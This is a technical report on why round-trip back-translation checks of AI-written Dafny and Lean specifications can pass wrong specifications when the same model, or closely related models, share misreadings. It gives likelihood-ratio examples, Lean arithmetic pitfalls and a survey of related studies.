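# Shared errors in round-trip checks of AI-written formal specifications

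## What is a round-trip check, and what is agreement meant to show?

A round-trip check tests a formal specification that an AI system has written. A formal specification states precisely, in a language a computer can process, what a program must do or what a theorem asserts. Usually, a language model writes it from a sentence in ordinary language. To check whether the meaning changed, a model translates the specification back into ordinary language, and a person or program compares the result with the original sentence. If the two agree, the specification passes.

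Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no expert who reads the formal language and no trusted answer to compare against. But one model, or two closely related ones, often does both translations. If the same misunderstanding of the formal language affects both translations, the two errors cancel, and the texts match even though the specification is wrong.

In this report, a *requirement* is an ordinary-language statement of what somebody wants, and a *specification* is a formal statement meant to express it. In mathematics, the specification is the formal statement of a theorem, without its proof. A specification is *faithful* if it means the same thing as its requirement.

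### What a verifier proves

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer gives each function a precondition, which must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in an array. The precondition is that the array is not empty. The postconditions are that the returned value is at least as large as every element and that it is one of the elements. Dafny converts the code and these annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an automated solver. If the solver proves the formulas, the function meets its postconditions on every input that satisfies the precondition, including untested inputs.

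Lean does a similar job for mathematics. Mathematicians write a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem statement means. The kernel checks only the first. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can define a complicated-looking statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, without having stated the Riemann hypothesis. It therefore calls for a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim when Lean's mathematics library does not already state the theorem.

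In work on translating mathematics, Lean often checks even less. The translated theorem ends in the keyword "sorry", a placeholder for the missing proof, so Lean checks only that the statement is well formed.

Neither tool takes the requirement as an input, and a simple case from Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, makes the consequence plain. Suppose the requirement is "sort the list", and a model writes this specification:

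```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
```

The second line is the postcondition. For any two positions in the output, the element at the earlier position is no larger than the element at the later one. In short, the output is in ascending order. Now take a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two positions, so nothing in it is out of order, and Dafny accepts the program. The specification lacks a second postcondition:

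```
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

This line requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Without this requirement, the proof would still be sound, but it would be almost useless.

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the user's needs. A verifier does only the first. Amster and colleagues, who trace the distinction to Barry Boehm in 1984, built a benchmark containing 182 Dafny items in which the specification disagrees with the requirement, and all 182 pass verification. The benchmark's design required them to pass, so the figure doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in practice, but it does confirm that verification doesn't protect against them.

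### Reading the specification back

A round-trip check translates a specification back into plain English to compare it with the original requirement. Given the sorting specification, a model writes, "The output is in ascending order."

That is an accurate translation. A judge, either a person or a model, then decides whether it matches "sort the list". A strict judge will object that the sentence never mentions the input. A more lenient one may well accept it, because someone who asks for a sorted list and hears that the output will be in ascending order assumes that the output is still their list. This judge fills in the missing condition from general knowledge of sorting, and the specification passes. An unfaithful specification that the check accepts is a *false pass*.

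The gap can also disappear one step earlier, in the back-translation. If the model writes "returns the list in ascending order", it has added the condition that the specification lacks, and even the strictest judge will find no mismatch.

One precaution is to hide the requirement from the model that does the back-translation. Amster and colleagues argue that a model which has just read "sort a list" is biased towards interpreting the specification as a description of sorting. Their tool therefore uses *blind back-translation*, in which the model gets the specification and any context needed to read it, but not the requirement. A second model then compares the back-translation with the requirement. Hiding the requirement removes the hint, but it doesn't correct the first model's existing assumptions about what sorting specifications usually mean.

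### The two designs

The check has three roles. The *formalizer* turns the requirement into a specification. The *back-translator* turns the specification into ordinary language (some papers call this step informalization and the model an informalizer). The *judge* decides whether two texts, or a text and a specification, mean the same thing.

In the first design, the formalizer turns requirement x into specification y, the back-translator turns y into a new text x′, and the judge compares x with x′. The sorting example above followed this design, and its outcome depended on how strictly the judge read, so the judge's instructions matter. Sun and colleagues have GPT-4 write three back-translations and then ask it whether each describes exactly the same behaviour as the original text. The specification passes if at least one does. This rule makes it less likely that a clumsy paraphrase will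 cause a faithful specification to be rejected, but it also gives a wrong specification three chances to pass.

The second design replaces the judge's opinion with a computation. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, apply it to 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. As before, x becomes y, and y becomes x′. The formalizer then turns x′ into a second specification, y′. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any interpretation can make a set of logical formulas true, checks whether y and y′ can ever differ. If the solver finds that they cannot, they are equivalent. If they can, it may return a counterexample, a concrete case in which one holds and the other fails. The comparison requires both formalizations to use the same vocabulary, so every prompt includes a fixed list of declarations for the legal domain.

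The solver compares y and y′ exactly, but the check does not use requirement x after the first step. In the sorting example, the back-translator writes "The output is in ascending order", and a formalizer that translates this sentence literally writes only the ascending-order condition again. The solver proves y and y′ equivalent, and the wrong specification passes. The check catches the error only if the second formalization goes beyond the sentence and adds the same-elements condition. The solver can then find a non-empty input with an empty output, which satisfies y but not y′. If both later steps are accurate, a wrong specification always passes, so the check detects a mistake in the first step only when a later step fails to reproduce it.

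Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the process may settle on a fixed point where both formalizations agree but neither represents the requirement, and they treat agreement as "necessary but not sufficient" for faithfulness. Even "necessary" is slightly too strong, since an error in either later step can make a faithful specification fail the check. They also compare x with x′ separately, using a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but they use those scores only to analyse the results afterwards.

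*Clover* includes a similar but shorter check. GPT-4 writes new annotations from the original English description, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the annotations under test. This keeps the original requirement in the comparison. However, the proof shows only that two formal readings of the same description agree, and both may omit the same condition.

### Where the check came from

Machine translation researchers were the first to use round trips. When they have no reference translation, they estimate quality from the agreement between a sentence and its back-translation. Wu, Jiang and colleagues brought the idea to formal mathematics in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022). They had Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, translate 38 statements from the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant, into English, and judged 29 of the translations (76%) more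 or less correct. Codex formalized about 25% of 150 competition problems perfectly when translating from English.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the material differed and the graders judged the English more leniently, assuming that a human reader would repair obvious slips. For example, they accepted an error that placed two points "in the same connected component of the plane", when the context called for the plane with a curve removed. As written, the condition is trivially true. This leniency did little harm, because Wu and colleagues proposed back-translation as a way to produce training data. A faithfulness check must be stricter, because it should catch conditions that have become trivial.

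Ying, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the round trip as a filter in *Lean Workbook*. They collected problems from an online mathematics contest forum and trained a single model to translate in both directions between English and Lean. Of 327,870 problems, 205,079 yielded a statement that Lean accepted as well formed. Many of these statements did not match the original question, so the same model translated each one back into English, and a second model, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, compared the result with the original and answered "same" or "different". It was told to consider every statement in the two problems and to answer "different" if any one differed. The filter kept 57,231 statements, or 28% of those Lean had accepted.

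A hand check put the accuracy of the surviving statements at 93.5%. That is a good result for an automatic pipeline, but the check covered only five to ten statements per topic, fewer than a hundred in all. In the first three rounds of improving the model, three experts studied and corrected the statements that had failed a test and provisionally counted those that passed as correct, so they would have missed any false passes. Some errors also persisted after the model was given corrected examples. For instance, Lean rounds down when it divides one integer by another, so an exponent written as 1/3 can come out as 0, and the model still got such cases right only about half the time.

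Others have since used the loop in different ways. *FMC* (2025) describes a pipeline, modelled on Lean Workbook's, that returns the details of a failed check to the formalizer for another attempt. *ITPEval* (2026) uses the longer loop, from x to y′, as a benchmark across four proof assistants. It counts how often the first and second formalizations pass the proof assistant's own check, which is a coarser signal than equivalence. Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, uses the similarity between x and x′ as a training reward. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, also derive a reward from Lean Workbook's filter, but their method is no longer a round trip because they drop the back-translation and show the judge the requirement and the Lean statement side by side.

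### One model in several roles

The systems differ a good deal in who does what.

| System | Formalizer | Back-translator | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | InternLM-Math-Plus-20B, further trained | the same model | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4, for the fresh annotations | GPT-4 | GPT-4 for texts, Dafny for annotations |
| Amrollahi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 | the same model | Z3, an SMT solver |
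| Shebzukhov | Qwen3.5-2B, further trained | a second model trained from Qwen3.5-2B | numerical similarity of the two texts |
| Amster and colleagues | none; the specifications come from benchmarks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

In the first four rows, one model or two models derived from the same parent do both translations. In the last row, the back-translator and the judge are different models from the same developer. Designers try to separate the steps. Amrollahi and colleagues, for example, make every translation a separate call that carries over nothing from the one before. But a new call removes only the memory of the conversation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe GPT-4's verdict as unaffected by its earlier call "other than by bias inherent in the model".

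If the formalizer and the back-translator both take the ascending-order condition for the full meaning of sorting, they have a *shared misreading*, the same wrong belief about an expression. The formalizer then writes the defective specification, and the back-translator reads it as "sorts the list", so x′ matches x word for word even though the specification is wrong.

Language models used as graders can greatly overestimate how often formalizations are correct. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, report that a leading formalizer had a published accuracy of 97% when graded by language models, but 67% when graded by a Lean expert. These figures concern automatic grading in general and do not show how a round-trip check would have performed on the same statements. It remains an open question whether agreement between x and x′, or between y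 and y′, is evidence that the specification is faithful or only that the translators are consistent. The answer depends on how often the two translators make the same mistake.

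## How much evidence is agreement when both translators can share a mistake?

A passed round trip is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful specifications pass more often than unfaithful ones. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more often. Doctors face the same problem when a patient tests positive, and they measure the strength of the evidence with a likelihood ratio:

```
likelihood ratio = P(pass | faithful) / P(pass | unfaithful)
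```

The top line is the share of faithful specifications that pass. The bottom line is the false-pass rate, the share of unfaithful specifications that pass. To use the ratio, one also needs the odds before the check, meaning the number of faithful specifications divided by the number of unfaithful ones. Bayes' formula, as *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives it for medical tests, then updates them:

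```
odds after a pass = odds before the check × likelihood ratio
```

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Amrollahi and colleagues write that agreement between their two formalizations provides evidence of a faithful formalization. That is true whenever the ratio exceeds 1, but the evidence is much weaker at a ratio of 1.1 than at 100.

In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 specifications, of which 200 are wrong, so the odds of faithfulness are 4 to 1. Faithful specifications pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, and the formula gives odds of 36 to 1 after a pass. Counting gives the same answer. 720 faithful and 20 wrong specifications pass, so 20 of the 740 accepted, or 2.7%, are wrong. The check also rejects 80 faithful specifications, a loss most users would accept.

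### Splitting the false-pass rate

The 10% in this example treats all wrong specifications alike. If the formalizer makes a slip that the back-translator does not repeat, the back-translation will usually expose it. If the two share a misreading, the back-translation reproduces the requirement and leaves the judge nothing to notice. So let s be the share of wrong specifications that come from shared misreadings, m1 the rate at which those pass, and m2 the rate at which all other wrong specifications pass. Then:

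```
P(pass | unfaithful) = s·m1 + (1 − s)·m2
```

If half of the 200 errors are shared and shared errors pass 95% of the time, with the other invented numbers unchanged, then 95 shared and 10 unshared errors pass. This makes the false-pass rate 52.5% and lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to about 1.7. Of the 825 accepted items, 105 (12.7%) are wrong. The table varies s and keeps the other invented rates fixed.

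| Share of errors that are shared (s) | False-pass rate | Likelihood ratio | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.0 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 4.9 | 4.9% |
| 25% | 31.3% | 2.9 | 8.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.7 | 12.7% |
| 100% | 95% | 0.95 | 20.9% |

When only a tenth of the errors are shared, the ratio falls by nearly half, and shared errors account for 19 of the 37 false passes. A better judge helps little. If half the errors are shared, catching every unshared one raises the ratio only from 1.7 to 1.9. In the last row, a pass counts slightly against a specification, because wrong specifications pass more often than faithful ones.

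Of the two pass rates, m2 is easier to measure, because a researcher can damage correct specifications on purpose and count how many still pass. In the benchmark of Amster and colleagues, blind back-translation passed 5.5% of the wrong Dafny contracts and 91.7% of the faithful ones. For Lean statements, the rates were 11.6% and 87.4%. The defects were deliberate alterations of correct pairs, such as a negated theorem or a changed number. None of them began as a model's misunderstanding, so there is no particular reason to expect the back-translator to share them. The resulting likelihood ratios, about 17 for Dafny and 7.5 for Lean, would make a pass quite strong evidence, but they apply only when s is close to zero.

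Estimating s would require specifications that a model got wrong on its own, back-translations by the same model, and someone to work out why each false pass happened. Without such data, designers have mostly assumed that the problem is negligible. Sun and colleagues do so openly in a mathematical analysis of *Clover*. Their upper bound on the chance of accepting a mismatched pair includes c0, the probability that the wrong output is the one the model would most often produce from that input. The bound never falls below c0, however reliable the rest of the check is, so c0 is closely related to s·m1.

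They assume that c0 is near zero, reasoning that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing will tend to understand things as people do. They concede that if the model did take "sort" to mean "find the maximum", only a human could correct it. They report no such case in their experiments, but this is weak reassurance because they wrote their wrong examples by hand and so had little chance of reproducing the model's own misunderstandings.

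A second analysis implicitly assumes that the two translations err independently, because it multiplies their error probabilities. In *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) have one model translate a formal expression into English and back. They argue that a false positive requires two mistakes, the second of which undoes the first, and they give its probability as (1 − pI)(1 − pA)pH. Here pI is the chance of an accurate translation into English, pA is the chance of an accurate translation back, and pH is the chance that the return translation restores the original expression even though the English is wrong. With invented values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is one in a thousand.

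Multiplying the two failure rates assumes the mistakes are unrelated. But if the model gets the first translation wrong because it misunderstands a symbol, the same misunderstanding will almost certainly cause a second mistake when it translates back, and that mistake will almost certainly restore the original. For errors of this kind, the probability of a false positive is close to 1 − pI, or one in ten.

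### Why repetition does not help

Repeating the check looks like an easy remedy. Karia and colleagues raise their formula to the nth power for n round trips, so a probability of one in a thousand becomes one in a billion after three trips.

Suppose a specification in the invented example must now pass the check three times with the same model. If no errors are shared, the expected number of surviving errors is 0.2, and 0.03% of accepted items are wrong. If half the errors are shared, about 86 shared errors and 0.1 unshared ones survive, alongside 583 faithful specifications. Then 12.8% of accepted items are wrong, slightly more than after a single pass, because repetition removes almost all the unshared errors but leaves most of the shared ones. Each further pass raises the error rate because it rejects a larger fraction of the faithful specifications than of the shared errors. After ten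 passes, 17.7% of accepted items are wrong.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that every unshared error has an independent 10% chance of passing each run. Some unshared errors may pass every time, for example because the specification has a misleading name. If one in ten unshared errors always passes and the rest never do, 14.1% of the items that pass three runs are wrong.

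The same condition applies to medical tests. According to *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, repeating even a fairly uninformative test eventually gives an accurate diagnosis if the results are conditionally independent. For a patient known to be ill, this means one result gives no information about the next. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* adds that tests built on similar principles tend to agree more in their wrong decisions, and two runs of one model with the same prompt are about as similar as two tests can be.

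Language models do repeat mistakes in this way. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly, sampled 15 more answers to each, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first. As Qwen and Llama models got larger, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, while other errors became much rarer.

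They then tried to detect errors by measuring how much the sampled answers varied. They scored the detector by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is chance. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The models are now old, and the questions were about trivia and school science. I expect the mechanism to carry over to formal languages, though the rates may not.

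Errors in formal specifications cluster in a similar way. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had Qwen3.6-Flash formalize one programming task 30 times. The task was to return the largest position at which an array element is smaller than its predecessor, or −1 if there is none. Only five of the specifications were correct, while eight had the same wrong meaning, which allowed −1 even when such a position exists.

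They also compared pairs of wrong specifications that the same model had written for the same task. The two specifications were logically equivalent in 25% of pairs on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, and in 10% on LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems. These figures do not measure s because they leave out the back-translator, but they show that a model's errors are far from random. Changing the task does not guarantee independent errors either. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives a case in which a program and a separately generated postcondition contain the same error.

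### Routes to a false pass

A wrong specification can pass for reasons other than a shared misreading. The earlier sorting specification, which lacks the same-elements condition, is an example.

- A shared misreading: both translators take ascending order to be all there is to sorting.
- Two errors that cancel: the formalizer writes "less than" where the requirement has "at most", and the back-translator carelessly renders "less than" as "at most".
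- A back-translator that writes what was probably meant: the specification looks like an incomplete description of sorting, and the back-translator supplies the complete one.
- Copied wording: the function has the name Sort, and the back-translator takes the word from there.
- A judge's oversight: the back-translation is accurate, but the judge overlooks the missing condition.

The classic case of errors that cancel comes from machine translation. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, put the idiom "tit for tat" through Babelfish, a free online translator of the time. Babelfish produced "melharuco para o tat", meaningless Portuguese in which "tit" has become the name of a bird and "tat" is untranslated. It then translated this back into "tit for tat". It had mistranslated "tit" on the way out and reversed the mistake on the way back, and would presumably do the same on every run.

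Whole texts showed the same effect. When the systems of that period could not analyse a sentence, they translated it word for word, which tends to bring the original words back. Somers ran four texts through five systems and scored the results by their overlap with reference texts. On one standard score, the quality of the forward translation did not correlate with that of the round trip (r = −0.04). On another, the correlation was 0.61, which Somers still considered far too weak to be useful. Somers concludes that round trips are good for "absolutely nothing", but limits this to automatic scoring and suggests repeating the experiments with human raters.

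Aiken and Park (2010), in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, had a human rate ten English passages that Google Translate had turned into Korean and back. These ratings correlated at 0.65 with ratings of one-way translations, and Aiken and Park concluded that a round trip predicts one-way accuracy. But the one-way translations went from a human translator's Korean into English, so the correlation concerns the return leg. Nobody rated the machine's Korean, which corresponds to an AI-written specification.

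The best evidence that a back-translator can write what was probably meant comes from an experiment in which Amster and colleagues let it see the requirement. The share of wrong specifications that the check caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the formal language, while the check accepted at least as many faithful ones as before. The back-translator most likely drifted towards describing the requirement.

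Blind back-translation removes this cue but leaves others. Sun and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes wrote correct code from incomplete descriptions or annotations, and that a descriptive function signature alone could reveal the task, so they replaced the function names with neutral ones. The names in a fixed vocabulary carry the same risk, since Amrollahi and colleagues report that their back-translations tend to repeat those names verbatim.

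The judge often misses mismatches too. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 turn annotations into English and compare the result with the original description, and this check accepted 30% to 40% of the deliberately mismatched pairs. They attribute this to GPT-4 detecting contradictions but often missing information that has been added or left out. A specification that is too weak produces such omissions.

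### What comparing two formal texts tests

In the second design, where a solver compares specification y with its round-trip version y′, a wrong specification can pass without any of these problems. If the first step drops a condition and the later steps are accurate, y′ correctly restates the weakened y, so y passes even though the translators shared no mistake.

Amrollahi and colleagues list a dropped condition among the errors their check cannot detect, and describe it as affecting both formalizations in the same way. But the second formalization matches the text it was translated from, which was already missing the condition. If the later steps are accurate, any error in the first step normally leads to the wrong fixed point they warn of, where the two formalizations agree with each other but not with the original text.

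The likelihood ratio makes the difficulty precise. Because the basic loop makes no use of requirement x after the first step, a specification passes if the later steps preserve its meaning, whether or not that meaning is the right one:

```
likelihood ratio = P(later steps preserve y | y faithful) / P(later steps preserve y | y unfaithful)
```

If the later steps preserve faithful and unfaithful specifications equally well, the ratio is 1 and agreement is no evidence that the specification is faithful. Better translators push the ratio toward 1 because they bring both probabilities close to 1. An accurate back-translation exposes an error in the first design, but here it preserves the error through the round trip.

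Comparing formal text with formal text is a sound way to measure how well a model translates. Karia and colleagues generate their starting formula from a grammar, so it is correct by construction and any change to it is a mistake. *InverseCoder* (2024) describes a similar loop from code to summary to code. It accurately calls agreement "self-consistency", because the loop treats the model's first program as the correct answer and measures whether the model can reproduce it. In a faithfulness check, however, the first formal text is the one in doubt.

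The verdict can still be informative if hard requirements cause more errors at every step. In another invented example, 500 of 1,000 requirements are easy and 500 are hard. The formalizer gets 4% of the easy ones and 36% of the hard ones wrong, again producing 200 wrong specifications. The later steps preserve 90% of the specifications for easy requirements and 50% of those for hard ones, whether or not they are faithful. Then 592 of the 800 faithful specifications pass (74%), as do 108 of the 200 wrong ones (54%). The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, and the share of wrong specifications falls from 20% overall to 15.4% among those that pass.

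All of that improvement comes from filtering out hard requirements. The share of wrong specifications is the same before and after the check, at 4% for easy requirements and 36% for hard ones. The check separates easy requirements from hard ones, but it can't distinguish a right specification from a wrong one of equal difficulty.

Amrollahi and colleagues describe difficulties of this kind in 26 legal rules that no repair attempt fixed. For instance, the two formalizations often used different substitutes for a concept missing from the fixed vocabulary, and they arranged the "and"s and "or"s of nested conditions differently. Such a rule is likely to cause both an error in the first step and a disagreement later, so the verdicts on such rules can tend to be correct even though the solver never receives the rules themselves.

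A back-translator that writes what was probably meant can also help here, although it does harm in the first design. If it renders the incomplete sorting specification as "sorts the list", the second formalization may well include the missing condition, and the solver will find the difference. However, the same tendency can cause the check to flag faithful specifications of unusual requirements, because the later steps may "correct" them into something more ordinary.

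Dai and colleagues tested such a loop on specifications the models had written themselves, with one model translating in both directions. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted a program's correct outputs and rejected those of buggy versions. For GPT-5.4 mini on HumanEval+, 21.4% of all specifications were correct, compared with 28.3% of those that passed the round trip. In the best case, Qwen3.6-Flash with extended reasoning on the same exercises, 49.0% of all specifications were correct, compared with 76.0% of those that passed.

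Across both benchmarks and all three model settings, these changes correspond to likelihood ratios of roughly 1.3 to 3.3. The ratios are approximate because the shares before and after the check come from samples of different sizes. They are well below the 7.5 and 17 for planted defects, but shared misreadings may not explain the gap, because the tasks, models and designs all differ. Accurate translation of wrong specifications would also lower the ratio.

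Repair makes agreement harder to interpret. When y and y′ disagree, Amrollahi and colleagues ask a model which step went wrong, redo that step and everything after it, and check again. With Claude in every role, this raised the number of traffic rules that passed from 67 to 128 out of 150. In about three quarters of its diagnoses on those rules, Claude attributed the failure to one of the two later steps, so the repair left the first formalization unchanged. A wrong specification that failed because its requirement was hard can therefore pass once the later steps have improved. The diagnosing model first compares y with the requirement. When a specification passes only after such a repair, the evidence that it is faithful comes mainly from this comparison, and much less from the solver's proof.

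## Which misreadings can the two translators share, and where do they come from?

Two translators are most likely to share a mistake where a formal expression looks like familiar notation but means something else. Lean contains many such expressions, partly because a Lean function must return a value for every input of its type. Where ordinary mathematics leaves a result undefined, or needs a larger set of numbers to express it, Lean supplies a default, usually zero. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists three of these defaults: 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers, 2/0 is 0, and the square root of −1 is 0. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) notes that the function that finds the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A specification that uses one of these defaults by accident still compiles.

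### Six expressions that look familiar

In an invented example, a bank's requirement is "The new balance is the old balance minus the withdrawal." A formalizer that gives all three amounts the type ℕ, Lean's natural numbers, might write `new = old - withdrawal`. Natural-number subtraction stops at zero, so a program can pay out 3 from an account that holds 2, record a balance of 0, and still meet the specification.

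Division by zero can make a false claim provable. In a second invented example, somebody falsely claims that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, and the formalizer writes `∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0`. This statement is true in Lean, because 1 / 0 = 0 there.

Division of natural numbers rounds down. If the requirement is "At least half of the members voted yes" and the specification is `yes ≥ members / 2` (again invented), two yes votes out of five satisfy the specification, because 5 / 2 is 2.

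In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) sort formalization errors into 28 types and publish examples of each. They had Claude Sonnet 4 plant many of the errors in correct statements. One of these statements, from the 2020 Putnam competition, is that the sum of 2^(k−j) · C(k+j, j), for j from 0 to k, equals 4^k. Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The planted error makes j run over `Finset.range k`, which starts at 0 and ends at k − 1. For k = 1, the sum is then 2 instead of 4.

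Another planted error omits the parentheses around the first factor in Sophie Germain's identity, a⁴ + 4b⁴ = (a² − 2ab + 2b²)(a² + 2ab + 2b²). Lean then multiplies only that factor's last term, 2b², by the second factor. With a = b = 1, the left side is 5 and the right side is 9.

Wang and colleagues found the next error, rather than planting it, while reviewing about 2,000 faulty formalizations by people and models. The requirement concerns n distinct positive integers, and the specification expresses "distinct" like this:

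```
∀ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ∀ j ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, i ≠ j ∧ a i ≠ a j
```

The condition requires that, for all positions i and j from 1 to n, i differs from j *and* the numbers at those positions differ. This can never hold, because i and j may be the same position. A theorem with an impossible assumption is true whatever its conclusion, so proving it establishes nothing about the original problem. The formalizer needed → ("implies") instead of ∧ ("and"), so that the numbers must differ whenever the positions do.

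The table gives two back-translations for each specification, all of them invented.

| Expression | Back-translation with the same misreading | Back-translation that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-number subtraction (invented) | The new balance is the old balance minus the withdrawal. | The new balance is the old balance minus the withdrawal, or 0 if the withdrawal is larger. |
| Division by zero (invented) | Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0. | Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, where 1/0 counts as 0. |
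| Natural-number division (invented) | At least half of the members voted yes. | The yes votes number at least half the membership, rounded down. |
| Range without its endpoint (planted) | The sum for j from 0 to k equals 4^k. | The sum for j from 0 to k − 1 equals 4^k. |
| Missing parentheses (planted) | a⁴ + 4b⁴ = (a² − 2ab + 2b²)(a² + 2ab + 2b²) | a⁴ + 4b⁴ = a² − 2ab + 2b²(a² + 2ab + 2b²) |
| "And" for "implies" (found in review) | The numbers are all distinct. | Any two positions, even a position and itself, are different and hold different numbers. |

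The two planted errors make their statements false, so no proof exists, and a failed proof attempt may prompt somebody to check the statement. The other four errors give no such warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which nobody noticed that the formal version of a problem by Paul Erdős was weaker than he intended until an AI system, Aristotle, found a trivial proof.

Errors like these occur in practice. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists both missing brackets and truncated subtraction in its taxonomy of misformalizations, with links to the corrections. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over FormalMATH, a set of 5,560 problems that models formalized and people then reviewed. The checkers raised 1,127 warnings about possible division by zero, 582 about subtraction that might be truncated at zero, and 423 about integer division. A warning means only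 that the checker could not prove the expression harmless, so many warnings are false alarms. A language model that reviewed the warnings from another benchmark dismissed 35% of them.

For subtraction and division, a back-translator can cause a false pass even if it can state Lean's rules correctly, unless its instructions tell it to spell out special cases. For example, it may be able to state that 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean and still write "minus", because that is the symbol's ordinary name. Missing parentheses show up in a literal reading of the formula, so the back-translator produces a match only if it misreads the formula or recalls what it should have been.

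### When the English hides the difference

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives an example of a wrong specification whose back-translation gets a perfect score. The paper's tool, Monty, formalizes statements about Java programs. It generates several candidate specifications, has a language model describe each in English, and has a model score how well each description matches the requirement, from −1 to 1.

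In the example, the method `add` inserts an element into a Java list at a given index. If the index is valid, the list must hold the inserted element at that index afterwards. One candidate specification checks this with `get(index).equals(element)`. But a Java list can also store null, a marker for "no object", and calling `equals` on null raises an error. The specification therefore crashes when a program correctly inserts null.

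The back-translation states the index limits correctly and ends with "the element at that index equals the inserted element". The judge found no difference from the requirement and scored it 1.0, the same as the correct candidate. The judge did detect the error in a candidate that wrongly excluded insertion at the end of the list, and scored that one 0.525.

In English, one null equals another, so the word "equals" in the sentence fits the comparison that crashes no better than it fits one that handles null. The example therefore doesn't establish that either model misunderstood `equals`, because the English may have lost the difference between the two comparisons.

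To prevent such losses, Liu and colleagues had instructed the back-translator to preserve every null case and shown it how to describe a comparison that handles null safely. That helps when a specification mentions null, but this one is wrong because it doesn't. Even a description that mentioned the crash might have scored well, since the judge was instructed to allow added edge cases and ignore fine-grained details. Monty caught the error by running the specification on automatically generated inputs.

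Ordinary mathematical words can also have more than one meaning. Liu and colleagues point out that people use "positive" both for numbers above zero and for numbers that are zero or more. "Natural number" is also ambiguous, because some people include zero and others don't. If a requirement covers all positive integers and the formalizer writes `n : ℕ` without the condition `0 < n`, the specification also covers zero. A back-translator might then correctly write "for every natural number n", and a judge who excludes zero from the natural numbers would accept it as matching the requirement.

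### Common text and familiar theorems

The simplest explanation for two models making the same mistake is that they learned from much the same text. In almost all of that text, a minus sign means ordinary subtraction and a slash means exact division. *Lean-ing on Quality* (Chan, Souliman and colleagues, 2025) describes formal mathematics as a "minuscule fraction" of what language models train on. A model that carries ordinary arithmetic over into Lean will do so both when it writes a specification and when it reads one, and a separately trained model may well do the same. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have traced a particular misreading of Lean back to the training text.

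Human-written Lean also contains such errors. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited the human-written specifications in one programming benchmark and found "and" in place of "implies" in 15 of them, precedence errors in 12 and natural-number truncation in 4. A model trained on human-written Lean can learn these mistakes.

Familiar theorems can also cause the check to miss an error. A back-translator that recognizes a⁴ + 4b⁴ may write out Sophie Germain's identity from memory instead of reading where the parentheses are. The formalizer may have only made a slip, without misunderstanding the identity, but the English now matches the requirement while the slip remains in the specification.

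Memory does less harm when the formalizer replaces an unusual requirement with a famous one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* uses the sentences "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" as an example. If a formalizer receives the sentence about odd numbers and writes the theorem about primes, a back-translator that has memorized the theorem will write "primes", and the comparison will reveal the mistake. Memory does the most harm when the requirement is well known, as it often is in benchmarks built from textbooks and competitions.

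### Training pairs that one model wrote

Developers can also create shared misreadings through the training data. Training a formalizer requires pairs of English and formal statements, and such pairs are scarce. Formal statements alone are plentiful in libraries such as Lean's mathlib, so developers often have a model, the *teacher*, translate them into English, and then train a formalizer, the *student*, to translate the English back.

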